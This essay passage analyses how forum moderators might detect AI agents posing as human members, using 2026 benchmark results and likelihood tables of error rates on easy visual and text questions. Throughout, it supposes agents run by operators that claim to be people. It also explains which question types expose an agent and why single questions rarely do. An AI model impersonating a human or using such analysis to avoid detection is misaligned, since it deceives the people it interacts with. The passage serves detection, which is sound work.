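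Questions that are easy for machines and hard for people work better when the agent has a reason to show what it can do. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes an entrance test for services that want to admit AI agents and keep people out, as Moltbook tried to do. The time limit is 15 seconds. Agents completed a round in a median of 7.1 seconds, while a person would need an estimated 148 seconds or more, mostly to read the challenge. The human estimate comes from a simulation, since no people took the test, but the gap is wide enough that even a large error would not close it. Passing shows that an AI did the task, but the AI may have been following a person's instructions.

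### Elementary questions in 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the 2023 questions is a Google benchmark described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with AI mistakes that had spread widely on social media, then wrote new questions to test the same abilities. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

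The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details such as the wording, objects or layout. An original question was included only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. This makes the exam harder for models than a random selection of easy questions would be.

Even so, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% on a stricter measure, which counts a family of four questions only if the model answers each one correctly four times. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on the stricter measure, 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%. An operator who uses a cheaper model could therefore be much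 easier to catch.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. These included mistakes about position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

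The exam includes text puzzles that require manipulating symbols by rules, as Wang and colleagues' letter substitutions did. Of its 544 questions, 228 use only text. If the best five models made the same mix of errors as all 18, they got at most about 2% of the text questions wrong, whereas GPT-4 without code got 79% to 94% of the comparable 2023 puzzles wrong. A moderator who sends marlow72 a letter puzzle today can therefore learn almost nothing from a correct answer.

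Picture questions vary much more. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual perception test, models from late 2026 still scored 4.6% to 27.5% at counting. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analyzed 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition. It attributes 53% to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning, and the most common specific cause was missing a decisive detail in the picture. But a picture crowded enough to be too hard for the best model may also be too hard for many people, so a moderator would have to test it on people first.

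On some spatial questions, at least one model now does better than people. *FlowBench* (2026) asks how a scene would look after something in it moved. On questions such as which objects would then be closest, people were right 87.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions such as how many objects would be nearby, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that GPT-6 Astra is about half as likely as a person to get a question of the second kind wrong.

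### People make mistakes too

Faisal reports that four people independently answered each original question in *Humanity's First Exam* and were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, while the best models scored 96% to 98%. The exam kept only questions that at least three of the four people answered correctly, so people would probably have scored lower without this filter.

If these rates held for marlow72, a wrong answer would be evidence that a person wrote it, because a person with a 9.2% error rate answers wrongly about three times as often as an agent with a 3% error rate. A moderator who treated a miscount of coffee mugs as proof of a machine would mostly accuse people.

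The average, however, hides an odd pattern in the models' mistakes. Each of the best five solved every task family at least once, so they rarely failed because a task was beyond them. They got a question right on one try and wrong on another, or solved it but failed a close variant. This unreliability is a form of inconsistency because the resulting abilities don't fit the person the model claims to be. Someone who can explain 1980s wiring rules in four good paragraphs should also be able to say which mug has no steam, even after the mugs are moved.

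The mistakes were also concentrated in certain families. If a model with a 3% error rate made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶), but the actual average was 85.8%. One randomly chosen question will therefore usually fail to expose an agent, but several questions of a kind that its model often gets wrong could expose it. To ask such questions, the moderator would have to know which model the operator uses or try several kinds of question.

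### What a wrong answer is worth

Suppose people get a picture question wrong 5% of the time. On the quiet forum, where 1% of accounts are artificial, the moderator asks an account this question and then two variants of it. The table shows how the evidence weakens as the agents' error rate falls, assuming that mistakes are independent.

| Agents' error rate | Likelihood ratio of one wrong answer | Chance account is artificial, one wrong answer | Chance account is artificial, three wrong answers |
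|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 14% | 98% |
| 30% | 6 | 6% | 69% |
| 10% | 2 | 2% | 7% |
| 5% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3% | 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

If agents have an 80% error rate, three wrong answers make it nearly certain that an account belongs to an agent. At 10%, agents still make twice as many mistakes as people, but an account with three wrong answers has a 93% chance of belonging to a person. If agents' error rate is below people's 5%, each further mistake makes it more likely that the account belongs to a person.

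The last column overstates the evidence if one mistake makes another more likely. A color-blind member, for instance, may fail every variant of the neon sign question. Suppose that, among those who get the first question wrong, 50% of people and 60% of agents also get the second wrong. The second mistake then has a ratio of only 1.2. For agents with a 30% error rate, two wrong answers would raise the chance that the account is artificial to about 7%, not the 27% given by using a ratio of 6 for both mistakes. Changing the kind of question, say from colors to counting, would make the second answer more informative.

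A run of correct answers is harder to interpret, because the published human figure covers only single attempts. If people made mistakes at random 9.2% of the time, only 21% would get 16 questions in a row right, and a perfect score would be about four times as likely from one of the best models as from a person. If instead each person understood a family of questions either completely or not at all, about 91% would get all 16 right, and a perfect score would be almost no evidence. Researchers would have to give people the same 16 questions to find out which is closer to the truth.
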